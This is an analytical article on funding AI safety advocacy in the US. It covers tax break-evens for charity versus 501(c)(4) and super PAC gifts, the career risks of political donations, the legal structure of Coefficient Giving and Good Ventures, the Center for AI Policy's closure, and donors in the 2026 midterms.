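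Hard money also buys cheaper advertising. In the 45 days before a primary and the 60 days before a general election, broadcasters may not charge a candidate more than they charge their most favored commercial advertisers, according to a brief by the Solicitor General (2026), who represents the government before the Supreme Court. They may charge super PACs any price. If a station charged a candidate $1,000 for a slot and a super PAC $3,000, the candidate's dollar would buy three times as much airtime. The rule does not cover online advertising, so candidates do not have this advantage there.

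Parties also get the discount for now. In March 2026, the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates broadcasters, announced that the discount also applied to advertisements that parties coordinate with candidates and to some joint fundraising committees. A federal appeals court rejected this reading in August, but the Supreme Court suspended that ruling on September 4. Lerman Senter's *Lowest Unit Charge Applies to Political Parties and Committees* (2026) stresses that the Court acted on procedural grounds and did not decide whether the Commission's reading was correct. The discount therefore covered parties in the 2026 general election, which made party money a closer substitute for hard money.

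Members of Congress with safe seats also want hard money because they can pass it on to colleagues and the party, and the goodwill helps them win leadership positions, according to political consultants who spoke to Astral Codex Ten. Under FEC limits, a campaign may transfer unlimited amounts to party committees but only $2,000 per election to another candidate. Members cannot pass on what a super PAC spends on their behalf.

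The argument against relying on hard money is that outside groups can raise much more. A reader who replied to Transformer's article compared $880,000 in contributions from Anthropic employees with the $25 million that super PACs had spent on AI-related races. The reader estimated that each dollar of hard money would have to be roughly 20 times as effective to have the same influence. Hard money has the advantages of cheaper advertising and better control, but these are unlikely to make it that much more effective.

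A group that spends heavily in one race can also change how politicians behave in races where it spends nothing. In 2024 Fairshake, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency industry, spent $10 million attacking Katie Porter, a critic of the industry who was running for the Senate in California. She came third in the primary. Astral Codex Ten concedes that she might have lost anyway, but many politicians took the result as a warning. A thousand donors could not have sent that warning by contributing to her opponents, because a campaign spends its money on winning its own race.

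The reader's comparison is less useful to someone deciding where to give. It compares the total influence of one company's employees with that of super PACs on both sides of the AI debate, but a donor needs to know what an additional dollar will do. A person with $7,000 for one race can give all of it to the campaign, so every dollar has the benefits of hard money. A donor with $1 million for the same race can give the campaign only 0.7 percent of it, and must give the rest to a party or an outside group or leave it unspent.

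## What an advocacy gift costs an individual

Donors cannot deduct gifts to campaigns, super PACs, or 501(c)(4) organizations, so a $7,000 gift to a campaign costs the donor the full $7,000. The same gift to a charity may cost a rich donor less than $5,000, because charitable gifts can reduce income tax. A dollar given to advocacy therefore usually has to do more good than a dollar given to charity to be worth giving.

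### The deduction in 2026

Taxpayers can either take a standard deduction or itemize, which means deducting particular expenses such as mortgage interest, state taxes and charitable gifts. The standard deduction in 2026 is $16,100 for a single person and $32,200 for a married couple, and most people do better with it. The Congressional Research Service's *The 2/37ths Limitation on Itemized Deductions* (2026) shows that only 9 percent of taxpayers itemized in 2023, compared with 83 percent of those with incomes of $5 million or more.

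In 2025, Congress reduced the tax benefit of charitable giving for people who itemize. Under the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, they can deduct only the part of their giving that exceeds 0.5 percent of their adjusted gross income, which is income before the standard or itemized deductions. In an example from Kiplinger's *3 Major Changes to the 2026 Charitable Deduction*, a person with an income of $200,000 who gives $2,000 can deduct $1,000.

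The law also limits the deduction's value for donors in the top federal tax bracket. The rate in that bracket is 37 percent, and in 2026 it applies to taxable income above $640,600 for a single person or $768,700 for a couple. Taxpayers in the bracket must reduce their itemized deductions by 2/37, so a dollar of deductions saves them 35 cents instead of 37. *How OBBBA alters charitable deduction strategies for 2025 and 2026* (Murphy, 2025) applies both changes to a donor with an income of $1 million who gives $100,000, and finds that the tax saving falls from $37,000 to $33,250.

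People who do not itemize can now deduct up to $1,000 of cash gifts a year, or $2,000 for a couple filing jointly, according to the IRS's *Topic no. 506, Charitable contributions*. Miami University's *The OBBBA and Charitable Giving* adds that gifts to donor-advised funds do not qualify.

### How much better advocacy has to be

Suppose a donor with an adjusted gross income of $5 million gives $1 million in cash to an AI safety research charity.

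- The floor is 0.5 percent of $5 million, or $25,000.
- The donor can deduct the other $975,000.
- At 35 percent, the deduction saves $341,250 in tax.
- The gift costs the donor $658,750.

For the same personal cost, the donor could give $1 million to the charity or $658,750 to a 501(c)(4) organization. The two gifts do equal good if a dollar of advocacy does about 1.52 times as much good as a dollar of research (1,000,000 ÷ 658,750).

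For an itemizer whose gift is above the floor, let *G* be the gift, *A* the donor's adjusted gross income, and *r* the tax saved per dollar deducted:

break-even = *G* ÷ (*G* − *r* × (*G* − 0.005 × *A*))

With *r* at 0.35, the figure rises toward 1 ÷ 0.65, or 1.54, as the gift grows. 1.54 also applies to a donor who already gives more than the floor and is deciding where to send one more dollar.

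| Donor | Gift to charity | Tax saved | Cost to donor | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income of $5 million, itemizes | $1,000,000 | $341,250 | $658,750 | 1.52 |
| Income of $1 million, itemizes | $100,000 | $33,250 | $66,750 | 1.50 |
| Income of $5 million, itemizes | $100,000 | $26,250 | $73,750 | 1.36 |
| Income of $3 million, itemizes | $15,000 | $0 | $15,000 | 1.00 |
| Couple in the 24 percent bracket, standard deduction | $10,000 | $480 | $9,520 | 1.05 |

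The donor with $3 million of income saves nothing, because the gift only just reaches the floor. If that donor instead combined five years of gifts into one, $60,000 of the $75,000 total would be deductible. The donor would save $21,000, and the break-even would rise to 1.39.

The couple in the last row save tax only on their first $2,000, where the break-even is 1.32. Above that it is 1, so they have no tax reason to prefer a charity.

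State income tax can raise these figures. *End of year donation taxes 101*, an online guide from December 2025, put the combined federal and state tax saving for people in high brackets at 37 to 50 percent. The new cap would lower the top of that range to about 48 percent, which gives a break-even of 1.92.

All these figures leave out the cost to the government, which loses $341,250 in the first example. A donor who thinks public spending does some good should therefore set a lower threshold for choosing advocacy over research. The deduction matters most to donors who think research and advocacy are about equally useful. Someone who believes advocacy does five times as much good should give up the deduction, even at the highest tax rates.

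### Gifts of stock

Many donors in the technology industry hold shares that have risen a lot in value. If they sell, they owe capital gains tax on the difference between the sale price and their basis, which is usually what they paid. Kaufman (2025), in *Don't Sell Stock to Donate*, calculates that a San Francisco couple with $200,000 of other income would owe $2,810 on a long-term gain of $10,000 if they sold the shares, and nothing if they gave them to a charity or a 501(c)(4) organization.

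A 501(c)(4) organization that receives donated shares takes over the donor's basis. When it sells the shares, it has the same gain the donor would have had, but it normally owes no tax because it is exempt. However, groups that spend money on elections are subject to a 21 percent tax that counts this gain as investment income, so one large gift of stock can greatly increase a tax bill that is usually small.

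Colvin (2004), a lawyer who specializes in nonprofits, compared several ways to give $100,000 of shares with a basis of zero. The table updates his comparison for a donor who pays the top federal rate of 23.8 percent on long-term gains.

| Route | Donor's tax | Recipient's tax | Left for the recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares to a 501(c)(4) organization with no election spending that year | $0 | $0 | $100,000 |
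| Shares to a 501(c)(4) organization that spends at least $100,000 on elections that year | $0 | $21,000 | $79,000 |
| Donor sells the shares and gives away the cash left after tax | $23,800 | $0 | $76,200 |
| Shares to a super PAC | $23,800 | $0 | $100,000 |

In 2004 the recipient's tax rate was 35 percent and the donor's only 15 percent, so Colvin advised donors to sell before giving if the group planned to spend on elections that year. That advice is now out of date for donors at the top rate. Someone who pays 15 percent still does better to sell, because the group would then get $85,000.

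The group can avoid the tax by selling the shares in one year and doing its election work in the next. A donor who wants to influence the 2028 elections could give shares in 2027 to a group that sells them that year and spends nothing on elections until 2028. Arnold & Porter's *Donations of Appreciated Stock to Social Welfare and Political Organizations* (2016) warns that indirect election spending counts too, so the group should not pass money to a super PAC in the year it sells the shares.

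Donors get no such saving when they give shares to campaigns, parties or super PACs, because the tax code treats a gift of shares to a political organization as a sale by the donor. In the last row of the table, the super PAC receives the full $100,000, but the donor owes another $23,800 in tax. This is easy to get wrong, and Transformer corrected an article that had described tax avoidance as a benefit of giving to campaigns.

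Gifts to charities get the best tax treatment. A donor who gives shares held for more than a year can deduct their full market value and avoid capital gains tax. In an example from NTI's *A Gift of Stock*, a donor gives shares worth $10,000 that she bought for $1,000. She deducts $10,000 and pays no tax on the $9,000 gain.

This double benefit raises the break-even. Suppose the donor with $5 million of income owns $1 million of shares with a basis of zero. Selling them would leave $762,000 after federal tax, so giving them away costs the donor $762,000 before any deduction. If they go to a charity, the deduction saves $341,250 in tax and lowers the cost to $420,750. For the same cost, the donor could give about $552,000 of shares to a 501(c)(4) organization that only lobbies, or $420,750 in cash to a super PAC. The break-even is therefore 1.81 for lobbying and 2.38 for the super PAC, compared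 with 1.52 for both when every gift, including the one to charity, is in cash.

### Gift tax

Gift tax used to be a serious worry for people who gave large sums to 501(c)(4) organizations. When Colvin wrote, a gift of more than $11,000 in a year might be taxable at rates of up to 48 percent, and nobody could be sure whether the IRS would collect. Gifts to political organizations were exempt, and some donors chose them for that reason alone.

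Congress settled the question in December 2015 by exempting gifts to 501(c)(4) organizations from gift tax as well. Estate tax can still be a problem for a donor who controls the organization, because its assets may then count as part of the donor's estate, according to Arnold & Porter.

### Money already committed to charity

Donors who want a deduction this year but have not yet chosen a charity can put the money in a donor-advised fund, as *End of year donation taxes 101* suggests. The fund cannot give to a candidate or a super PAC, or provide general support to a 501(c)(4) organization, so donors have to decide between charity and politics before they contribute.

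An undecided donor can instead keep the money and take the deduction in a later year. Waiting costs little if the donor's income is steady, but it can cost much more if the donor has just sold a large block of shares and will be in a lower tax bracket next year. People who have suddenly become rich therefore have the strongest reason to commit money irrevocably to charity before they have considered political giving.

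Many employees of AI companies are now in this position. Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026. According to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026), about half the company's staff take part in a program that matches the shares they pledge to charity. The match is three for one for longer-serving employees and one for one for newer ones. TechCrunch estimated that employees had pledged about $23 billion of stock, which would bring about $53 billion in matching shares.

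The match changes the comparison far more than the deduction does. If a longer-serving employee pledges $100,000 of shares, charities receive $400,000. If the match does not cover gifts to 501(c)(4) organizations, and the company would not otherwise have given the matching shares to charity, lobbying would have to do four times as much good per dollar as the charities to break even, before counting tax. Including the tax break-even of 1.81 for stock raises that to more than seven times. An employee who wants to fund advocacy would therefore normally do better to use shares or cash that the company would not match.

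Donors cannot deduct the full value of very large gifts. Each year, they can deduct gifts of stock up to 30 percent of their income, or gifts of cash up to 60 percent, and they can carry the excess forward for up to five years. A person with a steady income of $1 million who gives a charity $5 million of shares could deduct at most $1.8 million over six years. The other $3.2 million would bring no deduction, so without a match, giving those shares to a 501(c)(4) organization instead would cost the donor no more.

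Anthropic's seven founders have more freedom than employees whose shares are already in charitable accounts. They have promised to give away 80 percent of their equity, worth about $112 billion at the IPO price. But Canelakes reports that the company's filing calls these promises "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. Until the founders transfer the shares, they can legally use them for politics, although some people might see this as breaking the promise.

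Most of this wealth came too late for the 2026 elections. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). They have several months to decide how much to keep out of charitable accounts.

### Public records and government jobs

Gifts to candidates and PACs are on the public record, and a donor can lose a job over them. Even gifts below the $200 reporting threshold can appear in the record, because ActBlue, the main Democratic fundraising platform, reports every gift it forwards. This risk applies mainly to people who fund elections, not to those who fund lobbying through 501(c)(4) organizations.

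The risk is greatest for political appointees, who fill about 4,000 senior and advisory posts and usually leave when the president does. The White House personnel office checks donation records when it fills these jobs, according to *Considerations around career costs of political donations* (2025), an online post by a technical person who consulted about seven people in policy. The author heard of one person who lost a fairly important appointment because of a $25 gift to Hillary Clinton years earlier. Giving to both parties does not make a donor neutral, and a spouse's gifts can matter.

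It is illegal to consider political gifts when hiring for the roughly 2.4 million civil service jobs, but the author suspects that the Trump administration sometimes does. The author guesses that giving more than $10,000 to Democrats currently makes it about 20 percent harder to get such a job, with less effect on technical roles. The author had not heard of anyone being denied a civil service job, or losing one, because of a small gift.

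Very small gifts are the least worthwhile, because a $3 gift does almost nothing for the candidate but can mark the donor as a supporter of one party just as a large gift would. *Consider not donating under $100 to political candidates* describes people who accidentally ruled themselves out of AI policy positions with gifts of less than $10. When Stein-Perlman, who researches donation opportunities, reposted *Considerations around career costs of political donations*, he similarly advised people planning to give Democrats less than $1,000 to give either nothing or more than that.

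People in AI safety disagree about how many of them should avoid political giving. If everyone who understands the subject avoids it, candidates who support AI safety will face well-funded opponents without help from the people who care most. The post predicts that the government will need only one to five very senior outsiders in important roles, so it recommends that only the people best suited to such jobs abstain. Stein-Perlman thinks large gifts do enough good to outweigh the personal drawbacks for almost everyone.

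However, some of the experts who read the post argued that the executive branch has much more power over AI than Congress does. If so, one well-placed official could matter more than many contributions. A crisis could also lead the government to hire many AI experts quickly, and nobody knows whether it would then overlook their past gifts.

An advocacy gift probably poses almost no career risk for an engineer who has no plans to work in government. The risk is much higher for a policy researcher who hopes for an appointment under a president of either party, but that researcher can still fund lobbying through a 501(c)(4) organization. People in a few finance jobs also face restrictions on political gifts.

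### Donors a candidate may not want

A gift can hurt the candidate as well as the donor. In 2022, a super PAC funded by Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire later convicted of fraud, spent more than $10 million to support Carrick Flynn, a first-time House candidate in Oregon with ties to effective altruism. Flynn lost the Democratic primary, and some people in AI safety believe Bankman-Fried's support hurt him. The effect of that support is hard to judge, because few voters might have heard of Flynn without the money.

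Flynn could not have refused the help, since a super PAC does not need a candidate's permission. A campaign can return a contribution it does not want, so hard money is safer in this respect. But opponents can still use the donor list against the candidate. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reported in March 2026, from public records, that Anthropic employees had given $401,250 to support four candidates. An opponent could present those gifts as an AI company's attempt to buy influence, even if the employees wanted stricter rules for their own employer.

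One reader of the post on career costs doubted that a few $3,500 gifts to candidates who support AI safety would cause trouble. Another, answering a different question, pointed out that the same few hundred names keep appearing on these candidates' donor lists, which makes the donors easy to identify as a group. Both can be right, since a single gift attracts little attention but a journalist can add up hundreds. The post suggests also giving to mainstream candidates in the same party, which would make a donor look less like a single-issue activist but leave less money for the candidates who care most about AI.

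Charities can have the same problem with money from AI companies. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the safety of AI models, told Transformer that it refuses gifts from AI companies and their executives, and has turned down other donations to protect its impartiality. The group best placed to do independent testing may therefore refuse a gift from an Anthropic employee who wants to support that work.

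## How the large AI safety funders are set up and what they decline

Coefficient Giving, the largest AI safety funder, can legally pay for lobbying. Known as Open Philanthropy until late 2025, it recommends grants that several separate entities then pay, and one of those entities is a 501(c)(4) organization. The law is often not the reason Coefficient turns down an advocacy group.

### The entities behind Coefficient Giving

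According to Open Philanthropy's *Governance*, Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz fund most of the grantmaking and pay the operating costs. Tuna is a former journalist, and Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and the software company Asana. Their private foundation, the Good Ventures Foundation, has no employees. Tuna told Stanford PACS, a research center on philanthropy, that instead of hiring foundation staff they helped create a research organization whose recommendations other donors could use too.

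The people who investigate grants work for Coefficient Giving LLC, and most of the researchers work for a separate nonprofit. Neither organization makes grants. Staff recommend each grant, and one of the entities listed in Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure* pays it. The table shows how the rules on each type of money apply to those entities and to the founders' own money.

| Who pays | Legal type | General support for a charity that lobbies | General support for a 501(c)(4) organization | Super PACs |
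|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good Ventures Foundation | Private foundation | Yes | No | No |
| Donor-advised funds | Accounts at a public charity | Yes | No | No |
| Coefficient Giving Advisors | Public charity | Yes | No, but it may pay for some lobbying within its own limit | No |
| Coefficient Giving Action Fund | 501(c)(4) organization | Yes | Yes | Yes, if election work is not its primary activity |
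| Tuna and Moskovitz | Individuals | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Coefficient Giving Advisors exists mainly to pool money from several donors. Its two large pooled funds are a $125 million fund against lead poisoning and a $120 million fund for economic growth, Coefficient Giving announced. The Gates Foundation put $10 million into the lead fund, according to InfluenceWatch's *Open Philanthropy Advisors*.

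The same few people oversee most of these entities. Tuna chairs the boards of the LLC and the research nonprofit, and Moskovitz and the chief executive, Alexander Berger, sit on both. All three were also directors of the Action Fund in 2024, according to ProPublica's *Open Philanthropy Action Fund*. Staff can therefore study an advocacy group before working out which entity could fund it.

But the founders cannot move money freely between the entities. Good Ventures could give the Action Fund money for a charitable project, under expenditure responsibility, but not for lobbying. Tuna and Moskovitz can therefore fund more lobbying only from wealth they still own, not from money they have already given to the foundation.

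### What the Action Fund has paid for

The Action Fund is large for a 501(c)(4) organization. According to ProPublica, it took in $83.2 million in 2024, nearly all in contributions, and spent $58.6 million. It spent about $348 million from its start in 2016 to the end of 2024. Its grantees may use the money for direct or grassroots lobbying, according to Grantable's *Open Philanthropy Action Fund*.

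Little of this is known to have gone to AI. Grantable counts $37.4 million in grants for 2024, but only $16.8 million, in 29 grants, has a named recipient. Grants to foreign organizations may explain much of the gap, because the public tax form does not name those recipients. Seven of the 29 grants in the itemized list in Kindora's *Open Philanthropy Action Fund* went to AI work, totaling about $3.8 million, or 23 percent of the money with a named recipient.

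More than three quarters of that was one grant of $2.95 million to Americans for Responsible Innovation, whose paired grants with a sister charity came up earlier. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group, received $400,000. The other five AI grants were under $200,000 each and paid for things like a cybersecurity bootcamp and prizes at a machine learning conference. The Accountable Justice Action Fund, a criminal justice group, received $6.4 million, more than all the AI grants combined. The largest AI grant in the funder's filing for the previous year was $404,546 for AI safety community-building.

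The Action Fund had also used its political freedom in other fields. *Open Philanthropy Action Fund (OPAF)*, a profile on InfluenceWatch, a site critical of left-leaning donors, lists $2 million in grants in 2018 and 2019 to Real Justice PAC, which supports reform-minded prosecutors. In 2021 the Action Fund paid one lobbying firm $110,000 to work on federal spending to prevent pandemics. So Tuna and Moskovitz had an organization that could fund AI lobbying, and had used it to lobby on other subjects, years before they gave much to AI advocacy, though there was not much AI advocacy to fund before 2023.

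Their capacity for this work may be growing. A second 501(c)(4) organization, the Open Philanthropy Policy Fund, has the same Palo Alto address and an IRS ruling dated January 2026, according to AI Analytics' *Open Philanthropy Policy Fund*. The fund has no published finances yet.

Tuna and Moskovitz have also given to politics directly. In 2016 they promised $20 million to groups working to elect Democrats, which made them the third-largest donors of that election cycle. InfluenceWatch lists about $7.5 million more in 2017 and 2018, including $3 million from Moskovitz to MoveOn.org Political Action and $2 million to Senate Majority PAC, which supports Democratic Senate candidates. These gifts broke no foundation rules because the money was their own, but they make Tuna and Moskovitz awkward funders for a group that wants Republicans to trust it.

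### Other funders of AI advocacy

The Survival and Flourishing Fund runs grant rounds in which a panel of recommenders advises donors, chiefly Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who co-founded Skype. What the fund can support depends on where the money comes from. Tallinn's personal money can go to a 501(c)(4) organization as general support, but money he had placed in a donor-advised fund could not. The fund has backed several advocacy groups, including the Center for AI Policy, a 501(c)(4) organization. Unless Tallinn is an American citizen or permanent resident, he cannot legally pay for any election work.

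The Future of Life Institute campaigns for limits on advanced AI and also makes grants. Much of its wealth came from a very large gift of cryptocurrency in 2021 from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum. Because the institute is a charity, it may not support candidates, and if it has made the 501(h) election, it may spend at most $1 million a year on lobbying, regardless of the size of Buterin's gift.

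Smaller funds matter less for advocacy. The Long-Term Future Fund mostly supports individuals and new projects, with grants of $5,000 to $200,000, and is in a transition that may delay payments, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. Longview Philanthropy advises donors who keep control of their own money, so its legal limits vary by client.

Foundations may not legally fund super PACs, so the money in the 2026 elections came from other sources. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to the groups active in AI politics, reports that Anthropic had given Public First Action $40 million by November, double its original $20 million. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and some of its researchers gave to the affiliated PACs. Another committee, Guardrails Alliance, drew on employees of AI companies and on teachers' and professors' unions.

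### What Good Ventures declines

In 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would leave a handful of smaller areas, which made up less than 5 percent of its yearly grantmaking, and would not enter new ones by default. It gave its leaders' limited time and energy as the reason, and said the decision was its own, not that of Open Philanthropy's staff. It conceded that it was probably passing up valuable work. One field it declined to enter was research on whether AI systems could have interests that matter morally. Moskovitz told critics that attention, energy and political influence were scarcer for him than money.

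Such a decision has large effects when one donor dominates a field. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the career advice charity 80,000 Hours, saw them as a recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2024 round. By his estimate, Good Ventures supplied more than half of all philanthropic money for AI safety, and groups in the categories it had dropped had access to only about a quarter of the available money. The funding bar for these groups in that round was 1.5 to 3 times as high as before. The fund gave more than $19 million, exceeding its target of $5 million to $15 million, but still left good applications unfunded.

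Todd also described gaps unrelated to those categories. More than twenty think tanks outside the United States did not want to appear influenced by an American funder. Open Philanthropy's staff were busy enough to miss new groups that needed less than $250,000, so smaller donors could find them first.

The sharpest dispute was over conservative groups. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on Open Philanthropy's AI policy grants, addressed it in *lukeprog's quick takes*. He confirmed that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some right-of-center AI policy advocacy, though he called the boundary fuzzy. He did not think this should deter anyone, because other donors had millions of dollars, perhaps tens of millions, ready for such work. He wrote that groups that looked good enough to fund were still lacking after years of searching.

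Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong and had lost some of Open Philanthropy's support, did not believe this. He estimated that Good Ventures supplied about 95 percent of the giving Open Philanthropy influenced, a figure Muehlhauser rejected, and argued that its reluctance discouraged people from starting conservative groups. He also thought Open Philanthropy had little contact with the people who could do this work well.

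Both could be right about what they saw. If people expect the main funder to refuse them, few will start a group, and a grantmaker looking for candidates will find few. A donor who wants more conservative work on AI safety might therefore do better to promise money to a capable founder than to wait for an existing organization to apply.

Todd's account is now partly out of date. On October 1, 2025, Open Philanthropy reported that Good Ventures was now willing to support research on the moral status of AI systems and to consider a wider range of right-of-center policy work, case by case. But Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), published the next day, still used conservative groups as its example of promising work that might not suit Good Ventures.

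No law requires Good Ventures to refuse to fund conservative charities, because a private foundation may support them on the same terms as liberal ones. If Good Ventures changed its mind, it could fund them within weeks.

### Why policy groups want several funders

Even when Good Ventures is willing to fund a group, the group may not want to depend on it. Coefficient Giving argues that money is less interchangeable in policy than in areas like delivering medicines, because a policy group's funders affect how other people see it. A right-of-center group benefits from funders whom Republicans recognize as right-of-center, and a group working on European policy benefits from European funders. For this reason, and because there are areas Good Ventures doesn't fund, Coefficient believes it can offer outside donors opportunities that are much more cost-effective than Good Ventures' marginal grants.

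Many of Coefficient's top grantees also want no single source to provide more than a minority of their income. Such a cap creates an implicit match. If a group caps each funder at half its budget and one funder has reached that cap, each new dollar from someone else lets that funder give another dollar. If the cap is a fraction *c* of the budget, each new outside dollar lets the funder give *c* ÷ (1 − *c*) dollars more.

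| Most that one funder may provide | Who sets the ceiling | What $1 from small donors lets that funder add |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | The grantee | $0.25 |
| 50% | The grantee | $1.00 |
| 68.67% | Tax law, for a charity at the one-third public support test | $2.19 |

GiveWell, the charity evaluator from which Coefficient grew, lets Coefficient and Good Ventures cover at most 20 percent of its operating expenses (GiveWell 2017).

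A grantee's own limit on how much of its money comes from one funder takes effect long before the legal limit. A charity that got half its money from Good Ventures and the rest from small donors would score 52 percent on the public support test, far above the one third it needs. A 501(c)(4) organization is not subject to that test but may still set a limit to protect its reputation. When a group says it "needs" other funders, donors have reason to ask whether the requirement comes from the tax code or the group's own policy, because the group can waive its own policy in an emergency.

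Coefficient has occasionally offered formal one-to-one matches to push grantees to seek other donors. It also advises more than twenty individuals who give large sums to AI safety, and invites anyone giving at least $250,000 a year to get in touch. Smaller donors have to find these funding gaps themselves.

### The closure of the Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy was a test of how much lobbying the big funders would pay for. This 501(c)(4) organization wanted Congress to license the most advanced AI systems. In two years its staff held 406 meetings with congressional offices, drafted model bills, and persuaded three offices to change the text of draft legislation. In June 2025 it ran out of money and laid off most of its staff. It says that to restart it would need at least six months of funding in hand, or about $900,000 at $150,000 a month.

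Tax law made that money harder to find, but the Action Fund could have paid the full $900,000, which would have been about 1.5 percent of its 2024 spending.

Open Philanthropy considered funding the Center and declined. It told the director, Jason Green-Lowe, that it had an especially high bar for 501(c)(4) organizations, because political sensitivities and the lack of a tax deduction made money for them scarce. It respected the Center's policy ideas but doubted its political skill and lobbying record. It also said that an ordinary charity could do much of what the Center did best, such as developing proposals and educating policymakers.

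A charity with a budget of $150,000 a month, or $1.8 million a year, could spend $240,000 a year on lobbying under the 501(h) election. Foundations could provide the whole budget as general support if it kept its public charity status. As a charity, the Center would have had to lobby less and could not have endorsed candidates, which it did twice, but it could have kept its briefings, its reports and many of its meetings.

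Green-Lowe blamed the grantmakers. He estimated that US AI policy had three researchers for every advocate, and that the grantmaking teams had four people with research backgrounds for every one with advocacy experience. He found nobody on those teams who had made grants at a traditional foundation. Before working in AI policy, he spent five years helping counties choose which homelessness services to fund, using published scoring sheets. The AI safety funders sent him a few paragraphs or a form letter, with no scores or targets. He argued that he could not plan to deliver meetings or bill changes without knowing how many a funder expected.

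One grantmaker objected that groups would game any published target, for example by booking hundreds of pointless meetings. Green-Lowe replied that a funder could also score the quality of the meetings and overrule the total when it looked wrong. His reply is more convincing, since applicants can still learn from a flawed scoring sheet what the funder cares about. But his argument about how funders decide does not establish that the Center would have scored well.

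A former employee pointed to the Center's own failings. It hired too quickly, put people in jobs that did not suit them and lacked technical expertise. Its leaders disagreed about how to pursue its mission, and two members of the founding team left early. Several people who knew the funders told the employee that such failings mattered more than any general dislike of advocacy. The employee still thought funders set the bar for advocacy too high, partly because they feared a clumsy group could turn AI safety into a partisan issue.

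The record fits the critical explanation fairly well. At least five funders turned the Center down, including the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which had supported it before and now preferred other policy groups. In the same period, the Action Fund gave millions to Americans for Responsible Innovation, also a 501(c)(4) organization, which would be hard to explain if funders simply refused to pay for lobbying. But these funders know one another and often share a background, so five refusals are weaker evidence than five independent judgments would be.

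Nine individual donors giving $100,000 each could have kept the Center open for six months without anyone's permission. But they would have been going against the judgment of several professional grantmakers who had looked at the organization and found it lacking.

### Which gaps come from law

New money will fill some of these gaps much faster than others. Berger expects AI fortunes to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy (Stan 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*). His projection, from September 2026, depends on Anthropic and OpenAI both completing the share listings they were then planning. If 1 percent of the money went to AI safety, that would be $400 million a year, roughly twenty times what the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave in Todd's round. Many of the new donors will have their own politics and favorite projects, which should help groups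 that Good Ventures passes over. But much of the money will sit in foundations and donor-advised funds, which cannot fill the gaps that come from legal limits.

In the table, a gap is "legal" if a statute forbids or taxes the gift, "reputational" if the gift would look bad, and "strategic" if a funder could pay but prefers to spend its money or staff time elsewhere.

| Gap | Main cause | What would close it |
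|---|---|---|
| Foundations and donor-advised funds give no general support to 501(c)(4) organizations | Legal | A change in the tax code, or money from individuals, companies or another 501(c)(4) organization |
| Charitable money stays out of elections | Legal | Individuals, and for super PACs also companies and unions |
| Foreign donors stay out of American elections | Legal | American donors |
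| Conservative and European groups avoid relying on Good Ventures | Reputational | Donors who share the group's politics or region |
| Grantees cap one funder's share of their budget | Reputational | More donors, or a decision by the grantee to raise the cap |
| Good Ventures passes over some conservative policy groups | Strategic, and perhaps partly reputational | A decision by Good Ventures, which began to relent in October 2025 |
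| Good Ventures declined research on the moral status of AI systems | Strategic, and partly reputational | Good Ventures reopened this area in October 2025 |
| Large funders miss small new groups | Strategic | More grantmaking staff, or individuals who find the groups first |
| The Action Fund gave little to AI advocacy in 2024 | Strategic | A decision by its directors |
| The Center for AI Policy lost its funding | Strategic, made worse by tax law | $900,000 from individuals or the Action Fund, or a new start as a charity that lobbies less |

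## What individual political money did in the 2026 elections

The 2026 congressional elections were the first in which donors spent large sums both for and against AI regulation. Charities and foundations could not pay for any of it, and Anthropic barred Public First Action from spending the company's gifts on elections. Most of the publicly traceable money therefore came from individuals, from venture capitalists giving $25 million each to engineers giving $3,500.

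### The groups and their donors

Leading the Future, which started in August 2025, wants light regulation and a single national AI law that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and Greg Brockman and his wife Anna gave another $25 million together, according to Gage. The group works mainly through two super PACs, Think Big for Democrats and American Mission for Republicans. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reports that Brockman had planned to give a second $25 million but dropped the idea, partly because of a revolt inside OpenAI.

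Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, launched Public First a few months later to oppose Leading the Future. Public First supports candidates of both parties who favor stronger safeguards. Its 501(c)(4) organization, Public First Action, passes money to three super PACs: Jobs and Democracy for Democrats, Defending Our Values for Republicans, and the bipartisan Public First PAC.

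Guardrails Alliance, which two Democratic organizers formed in June 2026, mostly tries to defeat candidates it sees as allies of the AI industry. Its supporters include AI company employees, teachers' and professors' unions, and John O'Farrell, a former partner at Andreessen and Horowitz's firm, according to Gage and to Jenkins's *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (2026). Curi puts its fundraising at $11.7 million, including money for its 501(c)(4) organization. Another group, Tomorrow Together, uses the same strategy.

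Anthropic made its first $20 million gift to Public First Action in February. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) presented it as election money, and Anthropic mentioned no restriction in its announcement. When Anthropic (2026) announced a second $20 million in July, it said both gifts were only for public education and policy work, and that Public First Action could not use them to influence the election of any federal, state or local candidate.

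The restriction on Anthropic's gifts keeps that money out of campaigns, but the gifts can still free other donors' money for super PACs. They also raise the amount Public First Action may spend on elections. Under the common reading of the "primary activity" rule, a group that spends $40 million on policy work can spend almost $40 million on elections.

### The dispute over anonymous donors

Public First Action does not name its donors. On June 30 it said it had raised more than $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic had given only $20 million by then, and the super PACs' disclosures reveal little about who gave the other $60 million or so. In the second quarter, the Public First PAC raised about $3.4 million, including $1 million from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to Axios' *Pro-AI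 super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). In the same quarter, Jobs and Democracy received nearly $10 million from Public First Action itself.

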